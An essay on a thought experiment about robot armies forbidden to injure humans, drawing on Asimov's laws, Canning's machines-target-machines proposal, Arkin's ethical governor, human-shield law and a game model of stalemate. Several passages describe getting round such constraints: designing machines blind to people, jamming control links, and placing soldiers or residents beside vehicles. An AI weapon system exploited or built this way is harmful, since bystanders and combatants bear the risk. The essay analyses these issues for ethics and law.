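# Robot armies bound to protect humans: would war between them end in stalemate or escalation?

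## The thought experiment and the rules it assumes

This thought experiment in military strategy and ethics concerns a war between two states whose robot armies are forbidden to injure humans. It combines Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots with the practical question of what remains of war when armies can destroy only each other's equipment. No army is known to operate under the full rule, so predictions about such a war have to rely on theory and on cases that partly resemble it.

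Suppose a northern and a southern state both claim a border province with a town, a rail junction and two hundred thousand inhabitants. The northern state's machines hold it. The southern state sends its own machines across the border: armed ground vehicles, drones, and driverless trucks carrying ammunition and batteries. Neither army has people in its front line, but residents have stayed in the town, mechanics come forward to repair vehicles, and each state keeps some ordinary infantry in reserve. The same rule binds both sides' machines, and each side knows it; call this condition *mutual constraint*. The rule applies only to machines, so a soldier with a rifle or the crew of a bomber can still kill.

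### Three rules drawn from Asimov's First Law

Asimov and his editor John W. Campbell worked out the Three Laws of Robotics in 1940, and all three first appeared together in the 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law bans a robot from injuring a human being and also gives it a duty to act, since it may not, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The Second Law makes a robot obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third makes it protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. In 1985 Asimov added a "Zeroth Law", which ranks above the other three and protects humanity as a whole. The thought experiment leaves this law out because a robot following it may harm one person for the sake of everybody, and a state at war can always claim to be fighting for everybody.

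Asimov separated the two clauses of the First Law in the story "Little Lost Robot". Researchers on an asteroid work for short periods in radiation that does them little harm, but robots keep rushing in to "rescue" them, so the station obtains robots that have only the ban on injury. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, read the stories as tests of an engineering design and pointed out the flaw in this modified design. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards a person, knowing that it was quick enough to catch it, but once the weight was falling, the robot would not have to catch it.

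This section defines three rules for a machine army. The *target-only rule* allows machines to aim only at machines and weapons, which limits harm to people nearby but does not exclude it. This is close to what the US Navy engineer John Canning proposed. The *no-harm rule* forbids machines from doing anything they can foresee will injure a person, including an enemy soldier. The *protection rule* adds to the no-harm rule a duty to act when a person would otherwise come to harm. Of the three, it is the closest to the First Law as Asimov wrote it.

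One scene shows how far apart they are. A northern gun vehicle stands at a crossroads with a jammed track, its gun still working, and a mechanic is kneeling beside it. A southern machine has the vehicle in range. (Real armies do put mechanics near such vehicles: The Straits Times' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* describes one at work close to the front, on four-wheeled machines that carry 20 kilograms of explosives.)

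Under the target-only rule, the southern machine may fire. Its commander may have to choose a smaller charge or a better angle, but the machine has kept the rule even if the mechanic dies, because it aimed at the gun. Under the no-harm rule, it may not fire while it can foresee that the shot will hurt him. It can wait for him to leave, jam the vehicle's radio link, or park across the road. If the vehicle's battery catches fire and traps the mechanic, a machine under the no-harm rule may drive on because it did not start the fire, but one under the protection rule has to try to get him out, even though he will probably go back to repairing the gun.

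The duty to act creates a problem that a simple ban on harm does not. If the fire also threatens a resident across the street, and the machine can reach only one person, the rule does not settle whom to save. Clarke describes this as a deadlock within a single law; in Asimov's later novels, the more advanced robots escape it by choosing at random. Clarke also found that the First Law does not cover the case of one person who threatens many, and that Asimov, in several stories, let robots harm one human being to save a greater number. On that looser reading, a machine could kill the mechanic to stop a gun from firing on a crowded street. The protection rule follows the strict wording, so the machine may block the gun or move the crowd but may not shoot the mechanic.

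Much also depends on the meaning of "foresee". Clarke observes that a robot in Asimov's stories often cannot act without some risk to somebody. If the faintest chance of injury counted, a driverless truck could not enter the town, so any army that adopted the no-harm rule would have to set a level of risk at which its machines must stop. It would also have to define injury. One of Asimov's robots can read minds, and tells people whatever they want to hear because the truth would hurt them. For a war between machines, it is sensible to count only bodily injury.

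A machine can foresee harm only from what it knows, so an unscrupulous designer could get around the rules by keeping it ignorant. A character in Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* imagines a crewless warship with a robot brain that assumes every other ship is crewless too. It could slaughter people without knowingly breaking the First Law. The southern state could do much the same by building its machines without the sensors that detect a mechanic.

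Aiming only at objects does not guarantee people's safety either. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone with no radio link to an operator flew at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and its software selected the target, most likely the propane tanks. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that the drone missed, struck the wall of an apartment building and killed three people. The attack would have broken the target-only rule because fuel tanks at a petrol station are not weapons, but a drone trained to recognise gun vehicles can miss in the same way.

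### Whom the rule covers

A rule against harming people must specify whom it protects. It might cover only a state's own citizens and soldiers, civilians on both sides, or everyone.

The narrowest list changes little, since armies already try not to shoot their own side. It can even turn the First Law into a reason to kill. A commentator on the robotics site Robohub pointed out that a drone that kills attackers to save its own side's citizens both follows and breaks the law. In Asimov's later novels, the people of the planet Solaria build robots that recognize only people with a Solarian accent as human, so the robots can harm anyone else without conflicting with the First Law.

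If the list includes civilians on both sides, the target-only rule would add little to the existing law of war, which already forbids attacks aimed at civilians. The no-harm rule would add more, because the law of war allows some incidental harm to civilians, while the rule allows none that a machine can foresee.

The rules change warfare most when they cover enemy soldiers. Armies have always taken ground from one another by killing, wounding and frightening soldiers, and a machine that may not injure a soldier can do none of this. If northern infantry dug in at the rail junction, the southern machines could not shell them out, even while the infantry were shooting at the machines. One of Asimov's characters states the principle without exceptions, saying that a robot "may not judge whether a human being deserves death". The no-harm rule and the protection rule, as defined above, both cover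 everyone in this sense.

### What each side wants from the war

Whether such a war could settle anything depends on what the two states are trying to do. *Conquest* is taking territory or goods by force, without the owner's consent. *Coercion* is making an opponent give way by hurting it or threatening to. *Blood and robots*, by the political scientist Erik Gartzke (2019), explains the difference with a mugging. If the victim hands over his money, that is coercion, even if the mugger has already hit him, because the victim still decides. If the mugger knocks him unconscious and empties his pockets, that is conquest.

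If southern machines push the northern ones off the province's rail junction and stay there, they have conquered the junction. If they wreck northern factories until the northern government signs the province away, they have coerced that government. The no-harm rule limits coercion more than conquest. A machine army can still take empty ground, but it can't threaten to kill or injure people, which is the threat coercion usually relies on. It can threaten only property.

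*Resolve* is how much loss a side will bear for what is in dispute. It differs from capability, which is the power to win battles. Insurgents fighting for their homeland may have few weapons and still outlast a richer foreign army that cares less about the place. Gartzke argues that a battle between robot armies would reveal much about capability but little about resolve.

A war has reached *stalemate* when neither side can improve its position by fighting on under the rule, as when each army holds one bank of a river and neither can force a crossing. A side in stalemate might still improve its position by breaking the rule. That would be one form of *escalation*, a rise in the intensity, area or kinds of target of a conflict. Gartzke's history of the neutron bomb gives an example of the fear of escalation. Samuel Cohen, who invented the bomb, wanted a nuclear weapon that would kill combatants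 by radiation and spare the buildings around them, and he called it the most moral weapon ever invented. The United States adopted it reluctantly, amid fears that its use would set off a wider nuclear exchange in which whole populations became targets.

Critics who call a no-harm rule *self-defeating* may mean that the constrained machines cannot achieve what their state sent them to do, or that the rule leads to more human harm than it prevents. Either can be true without the other. If the two armies destroy each other along the river for a year, nobody dies and the border does not move, then the southern state's machines have failed in their mission but the rule has protected people. If instead the southern machines take the whole province in a week without injuring anyone, and the northern government responds by sending crewed bombers against southern cities, the machines have succeeded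 but the rule may have led to more deaths than it prevented.

### Today's machines, and Singer's objection

The machines that armies now use do not follow these rules. An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This definition covers some old weapons. A French analyst quoted in Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* counts the anti-personnel mine, which explodes when someone steps on it. Newer autonomous weapons, which can find a target that nobody chose in advance, are not yet in widespread use. A *remotely operated machine* is an uncrewed vehicle or aircraft that a person steers and fires from a distance. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) describes systems between these two types, in which software tracks or recommends a target and an operator decides whether to fire.

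Ground robots in Ukraine are still mostly operated remotely, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), and their operators aim them at people. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes five Russian soldiers killed by machine guns on three aircraft and two ground vehicles, all under human control. A rule written for robots doesn't constrain a person who pulls the trigger, so the army would have to order its operators to follow the rule or build a lock into the gun.

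Peter W. Singer, a writer on military technology (not the philosopher Peter Singer), thought the whole approach was misconceived. In *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* (2009), he objected that the laws are a plot device and that nobody knew how to put them into a machine. He quoted a roboticist who pointed out that the laws are in English and asked, "How the heck do you program that?"

The complaint about programming is now dated. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues gave AI models written rules in plain English and asked them whether particular instructions to a robot were undesirable. With the best set of rules, the models' answers matched human judgement 84.3% of the time, so about one in six was wrong. The scenes came largely from homes, offices and accident reports, and no enemy was trying to deceive the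 machine. Newer models may do better, but a machine that can read a rule may still break it in combat.

Singer's strongest objection has held up better. He wrote that armies put missiles on drones in order to harm people, and that military money pays for "robots that can kill". He added that no army wants a robot that obeys any human who gives it an order, or one that protects its own existence when its main advantage is that it is expendable. Those two additions don't affect the thought experiment, which borrows only the First Law and leaves orders to the ordinary chain of command. The point about killing is harder to set aside. It gives a strong reason to doubt that states would adopt the no-harm rule voluntarily, though it does not show how a war would go between two states that had.

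There are four main views on that question. The first is that the rule would spare people, because machines would wear each other down while soldiers and civilians stayed out of the line of fire. The second is that it would produce stalemate, because either side could stop the other's machines by putting people in their way. The third is that machines under the protection rule would not fight at all, since almost any act of war puts somebody in danger. The fourth is that the side whose machines were losing would reject the result and start attacking people.

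## The case that machines fighting only machines would spare people

People who expect a war between machines to save lives begin with the fact that the machines have no one inside. As Canning and Dabringer (2010) write in *Ethical Challenges of Unmanned Systems*, "Robots have no life to lose." An army can repair or replace a wrecked robot, but a soldier who loses a leg can't get it back. If the northern and southern states fought over their province by wrecking each other's vehicles, the soldiers who would otherwise have stormed the rail junction would live. John Canning, the US Navy engineer who proposed something close to the target-only rule, developed this idea into a plan for using armed machines.

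### Canning's proposal

Canning, chief engineer of a division at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, came to the idea through a legal problem. In *You've just been disarmed. Have a nice day!*, Canning (2009) recalled that the center brought its engineers together with Navy and Pentagon lawyers in September 2003 to discuss machines that could "decide for themselves when to pull the trigger". The Navy's lawyers planned to require a human operator for any uncrewed weapon designed to target people, but a machine that targeted the "bow" or the "arrow" and not the "archer" might be allowed to fire without one.

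In *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, slides for a Washington conference in September 2006, Canning complained that current practice in effect "welded" an operator to each armed machine, which ruined both cost and performance once an army wanted large numbers of them. He proposed to "let the machines target other machines" and "let men target men". A machine would find, identify and destroy weapons by itself, using non-lethal devices to make soldiers abandon their weapons and then guns or missiles to destroy those weapons. An operator would take over by remote control to attack people, such as enemy commanders, and each machine would have a "dial-a-level" setting for switching between the two modes.

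His motive was humane as well as financial. In the slides, he uses examples from Dresden to Vietnam to argue that needless destruction prolongs wars and makes a lasting peace harder to reach. In 2010 he added that these were his own views and not Navy policy.

The proposal is stricter than the law of war, which lets an army attack both people and things if they are military objectives. The slides quote an Air Force lawyer, Major R. Craig Burton, who said that in many situations his side could target the gun or the person holding it and "legally there's no difference". Canning did not propose changing the law, only that machines should not choose people as targets on their own. He expected this to help autonomous weapons pass the legal review required of all American weapons, where the critical question for them is whether they can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Human troops struggle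 to tell insurgents from civilians, who may wear the same clothes. Canning thought weapons would be easier to recognise, though he expected a machine to need a combination of radar, infrared and other sensors.

He could also point to weapons already in service. The Phalanx gun on American warships finds and shoots down missiles and aircraft by itself. The CAPTOR mine, in use from 1979 to 2000, ignored surface ships and launched a torpedo when it detected the sound of a submarine. So the United States had already accepted machines that select enemy weapons as targets on their own. These examples are poor evidence that such machines spare people, since a submarine has a crew. Canning conceded that people might still die, as "a secondary consequence of going after the weapon of war".

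Canning's comparison with landmines is weaker. Most of the world has given up anti-personnel mines, while anti-tank mines remain legal, and he took this as support for attacking things instead of people. But in his slides he also attributes the problem with anti-personnel mines to the fact that they stay lethal for decades, which is a separate issue from targeting people.

### An empty vehicle, a tank and a rifle

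Suppose a southern machine finds a northern gun vehicle standing alone in a field outside the town, recognises it and destroys it. There is nobody to warn or to separate from the weapon, so the proposal does what Canning promised. The remaining danger is to bystanders, such as the mechanic at the crossroads.

Canning and Dabringer distinguish weapons that a soldier carries from those he rides, such as a tank, and argue that a machine need not obliterate the second kind. It could instead make a "mobility kill", which disables the motor or steering, or a "mission kill", such as a hole through the barrel of the main gun, which would leave the crew unhurt in a tank that could not shoot. This is a real reply to the charge that destroying a weapon means killing its user, but it requires very accurate fire, and a shot that misses the barrel may hit the turret. Canning and Dabringer accept that risk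 because a tank crew is a lawful target anyway. The target-only rule would also permit the shot. Under the no-harm rule, a southern machine would have to let the tank pass unless it could stop it in a way that was not expected to hurt anyone.

Even a successful mission kill may not protect the crew for long. In his 2016 article *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow observed that a warship with wrecked guns may look the same on radar or infrared as one that can still fight. A tank with a holed barrel presents a similar problem, so the next machine to arrive may attack a crew that can no longer fight back.

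The rifle is the hardest case because the soldier is holding it. Under Canning's plan, the machine would first warn him that it was about to attack his weapon and give him time to put it down. It could also drive him away from the gun with Active Denial, a beam that heats the skin painfully, and then destroy the gun. Canning's "dream machine" would walk up to the soldier, take the rifle out of his hands, cut it in half with a diamond-tipped saw and give him back the pieces. The 2006 slides describe a harsher choice, in which the soldier can live if he abandons his weapon but will die if he keeps using it.

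The Register's *New Laws of Robotics proposed for US kill-bots* (2007) saw no problem with robots fighting robots. It accepted that machines might blow up tanks and artillery after their crews had fled, but doubted that the scheme would work so well for a Kalashnikov. On Burton's reading of the law, a machine could target the rifle without human approval and kill the man holding it, and the army could count him as collateral damage. The Register also doubted that a ship's radar could always tell a piloted jet from a missile, and noted that a ship that waited for a human decision might not survive.

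In his later account with Dabringer, Canning answers only part of this. The non-lethal devices give a soldier a chance to survive, and the saw would not hurt him at all. But if he endures the pain and keeps shooting, the machine can either keep taking fire or shoot at the rifle in his hands.

Sparrow's *Building a Better WarBot* (2008) raises two further objections. In some places men carry AK-47s by custom, so a machine cannot identify an enemy just by recognising a rifle. And a mortar firing from a hospital car park is plainly a weapon, but destroying it may kill too many people nearby for the attack to be lawful. An army unwilling to risk such results would have to keep its machines out of many places where it wanted to use them. Canning and Dabringer partly answer these objections by pointing out that a robot need not use a gun or missile, which would endanger bystanders. This helps with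 the first objection, because a man who carries a rifle by custom would lose only the rifle if a robot sawed it in half. It helps less with the second, because the robot would have to reach the mortar to disable it that way.

### Fewer soldiers, no anger and time to wait

The humane case for machines rests partly on experience, as well as on Canning's rule about targets. American forces had almost no bomb-disposal robots at the start of the Iraq war and thousands by 2010. According to Canning and Dabringer, the technicians knew that every mangled robot in the repair shop meant at least one life saved. If both armies sent machines forward, both would save soldiers in this way.

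Some soldiers would still go into danger because of the machines. Canning and Dabringer mention reports of troops who grew attached to their robots and took excessive risks under fire to retrieve them. Sparrow thought commanders would also send people to rescue an expensive machine or keep it out of enemy hands, and cited a British major's testimony that troops had already endangered themselves trying to recover crashed drones. Cheaper machines would give commanders less reason to attempt a rescue, but they would probably fail more often, and people would then have to finish the machines' missions.

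A machine also feels no fear or anger. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used this to argue for autonomous weapons, along with their better sensors and freedom from human biases. He was defending machines that may fire at people, which Canning opposed. Canning thought that any "ethics module" would arrive with bugs, and that government lawyers were unlikely to approve a machine that chose on its own to kill people. But the point about anger also applies to machines that may attack only machines, because they too will come across people. A southern vehicle has no urge to avenge the ten others that northern guns have just destroyed. A person operating a vehicle remotely can still get angry. Sparrow quotes a drone operator who called the feeling "pretty powerful" when American troops came under fire.

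Antonio Salinas, a US Army officer who led soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan, thinks fear does more good than Arkin's argument allows. In *Will Fearless and Tireless Robots Lead to More Terrifying Wars?* (2024), he wrote that human units usually withdraw or surrender long before they have lost the means to fight. Soldiers freeze and hesitate, and American soldiers learn that they need not follow unlawful orders. Machines would fight until none were left and attack whatever their programmers chose. Most of this matters less when the targets are empty vehicles, because even a fight to the last machine can end without a death. The point about unlawful orders is more troubling, because no machine would refuse if the southern government dropped the rule and reprogrammed its army to fire on people.

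Finally, a machine can hold its fire when a soldier might not. A soldier who sees someone carrying a long object at dusk may shoot because waiting could get him killed. Arkin argued that designers could build a robot to take that risk and look again. Sparrow, despite his doubts about robotic weapons, similarly argued that remote operators should "err on the side of caution" before they kill, since they are in no danger, and that designers can build in checks that would be impractical for a soldier on the spot. He also concluded that self-defence gives much weaker grounds for shooting back at people who fire on a machine, because no operator's life is at stake. In his 2006 slides, Canning took the opposite view, that a machine under attack should "take out the source of incoming fire" because hostile intent is by then clear. He did not specify whether the source was the gun or the gunner,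 and with a rifle the distinction may make no practical difference.

Waiting before firing would lead to fewer deaths in a war between machines, but it can still lead to the loss of machines. Sparrow acknowledged that friendly troops nearby may need a quick response on some missions, though this would be rare if neither army had people at the front. He also noted that modern combat, especially in the air, may be decided by choices made in seconds, so a machine that takes longer to check its target may lose to a faster one. This would be less of a problem if both sides' machines had to check for people before firing.

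### Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons, applied to machine targets

Sparrow's 2016 article supports a treaty against autonomous weapons, but his reasons apply mostly to machines that attack people. He thought such weapons would be unfit for cities for the foreseeable future. The drone that hit the apartment building in Zaporizhzhia was attacking in such a place. A robot in a city would have to tell an assault rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, and then judge whether the person carrying it was taking part in the fighting. Tanks, self-propelled guns and aircraft are easier to identify because their outlines and their radar and heat signatures usually set them apart from civilian vehicles. Sparrow accepted that in a limited area with few civilians, machines might pick out such targets more reliably than people do. In the border province, that favours a battle in the open country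 over one in the town.

Recognising a tank correctly does not settle whether a machine may destroy it. Civilians may be nearby, and children sometimes climb on old tanks in playgrounds. The crew may have surrendered or be too badly wounded to fight, which Sparrow thought would be very hard for machines to detect. An uncrewed vehicle avoids the problem of surrender because nobody is on board.

Sparrow's deeper objection concerns respect. He drew on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's principle that even in war one must treat an enemy as a person, so that whatever one does to him expresses an attitude to him and not merely to the situation. That relationship seems to be missing when a robot picks its victim. Sparrow considered the reply that the robot is only a tool, like a cruise missile, and that the commander who launches it does the killing. He found this often plausible but answered that the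 choice of tool can itself be disrespectful. He argued that most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone shows contempt for that person's life, much as mutilating a corpse does. He admitted that relying on shared feeling makes the argument weaker than critics of these weapons might like.

However strong the argument is, it does not apply to an empty gun vehicle, which has no humanity to disrespect. It does apply once the mechanic kneels beside the vehicle, because Nagel's principle, as Sparrow reads it, also covers people who might die in an attack aimed at someone else.

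Arkin and Sparrow also disagree about the standard that machines must meet. Arkin thinks it is enough for them to behave better than human soldiers. Sparrow replied that an army cannot excuse killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that others kill three. His reply is a good objection to calling such an attack permissible. But Arkin's comparison is the right one for judging whether the rule would spare people, because that depends on how many are killed.

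The death toll also depends on how many wars are fought. Sparrow expected robotic weapons to make war more likely because a government that risks no soldiers has less reason to hold back. His *Predators or plowshares* rejected the idea that such weapons were coming because they offered a less destructive way to fight. Salinas likewise doubted that anyone would protest to bring "our machines" home. Ten machine wars with a few accidental deaths in each could still kill fewer people than one ordinary war, as long as none of the ten became an ordinary war.

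### What the view has to assume

War between machines would spare people only if both states kept to machine targets even while losing. Canning's proposal does not require this. It leaves the targeting of people to human operators, who can use the dial on each machine to switch to human targets during a battle. The southern army could follow his plan exactly, let its machines wreck the northern vehicles, and then have operators use the same machines to shoot the infantry at the rail junction. To prevent that, the two states would also have to promise not to target people, and each would have to trust the other to keep that promise.

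The losing state must also accept the result. After the northern state loses its last machine at the junction, it still has infantry and crewed bombers. Sparrow warned that a government may start a conflict expecting to risk only machines, then discover that it cannot win, or even withdraw without disaster, unless it sends people. The hope that machine war would spare people depends on the northern government giving up the province instead.

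## Why people placed near machines could bring the fighting to a stalemate

If the no-harm rule stops southern machines from firing at a gun vehicle with even one mechanic beside it, the northern army could keep somebody there all the time. The northern government could try this before giving up the province or sending in crewed bombers. How well it would work depends on how southern engineers build the rule into their weapons.

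### Building the rule into a weapon

Before each shot, a machine under the no-harm rule would have to search the target area for people, using cameras, infrared sensors and radar. It would then predict how far blast and fragments would travel, whether the target's ammunition would explode, and who could be hurt. If the risk of injury to anyone exceeded its army's limit, a separate component between the targeting software and the trigger would block the shot.

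The no-harm rule is in one respect easier to program than the law of war. Human Rights Watch's *The Dangers of Killer Robots and the Need for a Preemptive Ban* (2016) explains that an attacker must legally balance the civilian harm it expects against the military advantage. The no-harm rule needs only the estimate of harm, because there is nothing to weigh it against. Human Rights Watch quotes a critic of its position who was sure that engineers could program a machine to estimate the likelihood of civilian harm, but doubted that machines would soon make robust assessments of a strike. The estimate still has to be good, and the Australian Army Research Centre reported that there was not yet any evidence that image-recognition software improves soldiers' ethical decisions, partly because researchers had done so little testing.

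Arkin, who argued that machines would fight without anger, built a prototype of such a check with US Army money. He called it an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits, and his team ran it on a simulated drone. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. The governor turns sensor data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital". It then compares these with a list of prohibitions taken from the law of war and the orders for the mission, and a single violation stops the attack. Even if nothing is violated, the governor blocks the attack unless an instruction requires it.

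The governor then chooses the
weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least harm. Arkin's team gave it invented figures for attacks on a small convoy. A chain gun had a 2% chance of success and endangered civilians within one foot, a Hellfire missile had a 20% chance and endangered those within 20 feet, and a guided bomb had a 90% chance and endangered those within 2,000 feet. The governor compares the remaining harm with the target's importance. It allows no collateral damage for a target at the lowest of five levels and a great deal for one at the highest.

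Two of the simulations show how far this falls short of the no-harm rule. In one, the drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery is a protected cultural site. The drone could have bombed the same soldiers elsewhere in the zone. In the other, a convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor approved the bomb after finding a release point that spared both buildings, although the bomb might kill the people in the taxi.

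To turn the governor into a no-harm check, engineers would have to forbid all collateral damage however important the target, count enemy soldiers among the people at risk, and remove the operator overrides in Arkin's design. The software changes are small, but on Arkin's invented figures they would badly weaken the weapon. One person standing 100 feet from the convoy would rule out the bomb and cut the chance of success from 90% to 20%. A person within 20 feet would also rule out the missile, leaving only the gun, which has a 2% chance of success.

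Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Defense Department meant to use his design. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, considered the design the most advanced prototype of its kind but too ambitious. They argued that a machine that reasons about everything the law permits may introduce fatal errors, especially when it must settle conflicting interests.

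They proposed a "minimally-just" weapon instead. People would choose its target in the usual way, and the weapon would carry a short, fixed list of things it must not hit: the Red Cross symbol, sites such as hospitals and schools whose locations its programmers had entered, and signals of surrender. If it unexpectedly detected one of these in the target area, it would not carry out the order to attack.

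This is simpler than Arkin's governor, but it would not save the mechanic at the crossroads, who is neither surrendering nor wearing a red cross. The word "unexpectedly" also limits the protection. If southern officers knew a clinic stood beside the target and approved the strike anyway, the weapon would carry it out, because Galliott and Scholz leave that decision to the people who choose targets. One of their examples, a guided bomb that strikes a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses it, suggests they hoped for wider protection. But to prevent that attack, the weapon would have to recognise passengers or their train as well as symbols and sites.

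### Putting people among the machines

Suppose the southern state has overcome these difficulties and its machines reliably hold fire whenever a shot would hurt someone. The northern army moves its repair workshop in among the gun vehicles and tells its reserve infantry to sleep beside them. It has one soldier ride on each vehicle that leaves the junction, and it parks the remaining vehicles in the town, where residents walk past all day. The southern machines can see every northern gun but can't fire at any of them.

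Galliott and Scholz considered enemies who exploit a weapon's restraint. A force might paint a red cross on an ammunition truck, which is perfidy under the law and a war crime in many circumstances. They replied that an attacker could check the site with the Red Cross and watch for the same trick elsewhere. They also discussed research in which image software misread altered stop signs as speed limits, and pointed to a second team whose detectors recognised the same signs every time.

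Those defences work against false signs. The soldier on the northern vehicle is real, so checking again will only confirm that he is there. Better sensors on the southern machines would help the northern army, because it could rely on them to detect him.

An army can protect a truck by seating someone on it, but a small drone can't carry a passenger. An army with more vehicles than people to spare must also leave some vehicles unprotected. Drones might therefore keep fighting over open country while the ground vehicles stood still. But they would have to stop over a town, since the wreckage would fall on residents.

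Under the target-only rule, the stalemate would be much weaker, because a soldier standing beside a gun would not protect the gun. The law on harm to civilians would still limit attacks in the town.

### What the law forbids

The law of war already bans using people as human shields to protect military assets from attack. Médecins Sans Frontières' *Human Shields* distinguishes active shielding, in which an army moves civilians to its military targets, from passive shielding, in which it moves the targets to the civilians. Both are unlawful. According to a summary by the law website Just Security, the ban is absolute and covers volunteers as well as people an army forces into place. But the Statute of the International Criminal Court is the only treaty that explicitly makes shielding a war crime.

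The use of human shields is well documented. HR Voices' *Rule 97. Human Shields*, which reproduces the Red Cross's text on the customary rule, describes forces in the former Yugoslavia and Liberia that rounded up civilians and put them in front of military units. It also describes captors who held peacekeepers at an ammunition bunker, a radar site and a communications centre that NATO aircraft might have bombed. The war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia called this treatment of the peacekeepers the use of human shields. These forces all exploited an enemy's reluctance to kill, which might have given way if the target had been important enough. People would be more dependable shields against machines with a no-harm rule in their software, because the rule makes no exception for important targets.

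The legal ban on human shields doesn't cover the easiest way to exploit the no-harm rule. The ban protects civilians, prisoners, medical staff and the wounded, but an army may station its own fit soldiers beside its guns, as armies always have. Under the law of war, those soldiers don't shield the guns, because an enemy may attack combatants directly, as the legal casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains. But a machine bound by the no-harm rule couldn't attack the guns if doing so would harm the soldiers. The northern army could therefore immobilise every southern machine near its vehicles without committing a crime.

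The town's residents might also protect the vehicles, even if no one is using the residents as shields in the legal sense. Under the customary rule, an army uses human shields only if it deliberately puts people and targets together with the specific aim of preventing an attack. The northern army could truthfully say that its guns are near the rail junction because the junction matters, and that the residents are there because they live there.

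An attack can be lawful even when the enemy deliberately uses civilians as shields. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaty on the conduct of hostilities, the attacker still has duties to civilians, but those duties allow an attack if the expected civilian harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander who really needs to destroy the northern guns may therefore do so knowing that some civilians will probably die.

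Much of the legal writing on autonomous weapons assumes that armies can avoid the problem by choosing where to use them. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), for example, argues that the duty to tell civilians from combatants limits when and where armies may deploy such weapons, but gives no grounds for banning them all. Current practice is mostly cautious. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes weapons that attack missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians, though it warns that armies are loosening these limits. Choosing an empty place works as long as the enemy leaves it empty, and the southern state can't rely on that when the northern state gains by putting people there.

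In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson and Waxman also expected the first such weapons to fight other machines or to operate where there were few civilians. They thought it a mistake to begin the legal debate with the hardest environments. But they considered enemies who hide among civilians. They imagined a later robot that would fire on its own unless it expected collateral damage above a set level, in which case it would stop and ask a superior for permission.

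Such a robot would make shields less dependable, since the northern army could not be sure the superior would refuse. But once a person can authorise a shot that the robot expects to injure someone, the robot is no longer under the no-harm rule. Anderson and Waxman also noted that an enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its controllers. If the northern army did this, the robot would be left waiting for an answer, and the shield would work again.

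The philosophical argument for a stricter rule has the same problem. *Handle with Care* (2023) argues that the reasons for letting soldiers harm innocent people in war do not extend to robots. If so, a southern robot should hold its fire in cases where a southern soldier could lawfully shoot. This may well be the right moral standard, and the army that put its guns among the residents would then be to blame for endangering them. But a stricter standard for robots than for soldiers gives the enemy more reason to put people in the robots' way.

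### A game with two choices

A simple game shows when both states would mix people in with their machines. Suppose, for illustration, that the province is worth 100 to each state, and each must choose whether to mix people in or keep them apart. Mixing lowers a state's payoff by *r*, the risk to those people as their government values it.

If both states keep people away from their machines, the machines fight. Each state can expect half the province's value, which is 50, and loses machines worth 20, which leaves it with 30. If only one state places people among its machines, they can attack the other state's machines without being shot at in return. That state takes the whole province, loses machines worth 5 and ends with 95 − *r*, while its opponent loses machines worth 20 and gets nothing. If both states place people among their machines, neither can attack. Each keeps half the province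 and all its machines, which gives it 50 − *r*.

| | South keeps people apart | South mixes people in |
|---|---|---|
| **North keeps people apart** | North 30, South 30 | North −20, South 95 − *r* |
| **North mixes people in** | North 95 − *r*, South −20 | North 50 − *r*, South 50 − *r* |

If the southern state keeps its people apart, the northern state does better by mixing when 95 − *r* is more than 30, or when *r* is below 65. If the southern state mixes, the northern state does better by mixing when 50 − *r* is more than −20, or when *r* is below 70. So for any *r* below 65, mixing is the better choice whatever the southern state does. The southern government faces the same figures, so it mixes too, and the fighting stops.

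Each government then has 50 − *r*, and if *r* is above 20, that is less than the 30 it would have had in an open battle. With *r* at 40, each gets 10 instead of 30. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had both chosen differently. Both governments would prefer that both kept people away from the machines, but a government that was the only one to do so would do worse than if it had put people there too.

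When *r* is below 20, both states are content with the stalemate because it saves their machines. Between 65 and 70, each does best by copying the other, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Above 70, neither state mixes people with its machines.

*r* depends largely on how reliable the rule is. If the rule worked perfectly, the soldier riding on a northern vehicle would have little to fear from southern machines. *r* would then cover only battery fires and similar accidents, and might be well below 20. The two armies would face each other for years with hardly anyone hurt, and the rule would be self-defeating only because the machines could not do what their states sent them to do.

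The danger to that soldier grows if southern machines sometimes fail to recognise a person. It grows further if the southern state sends infantry or crewed bombers, or drops the rule. He would then be sitting on the most obvious target in the province, and only because of the rule. The rule would be self-defeating in the other sense, causing more human harm than it prevents, only if more people were hurt in this way than an unrestricted war would have hurt.

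The governments may also misjudge *r*. Suppose northern officials put the risk to the town's residents at 10, while the residents would put it at 50. The government would mix the residents in with the machines and believe it had done well, with 40 instead of 30. A stalemate can therefore suit both governments and still be bad for the residents.

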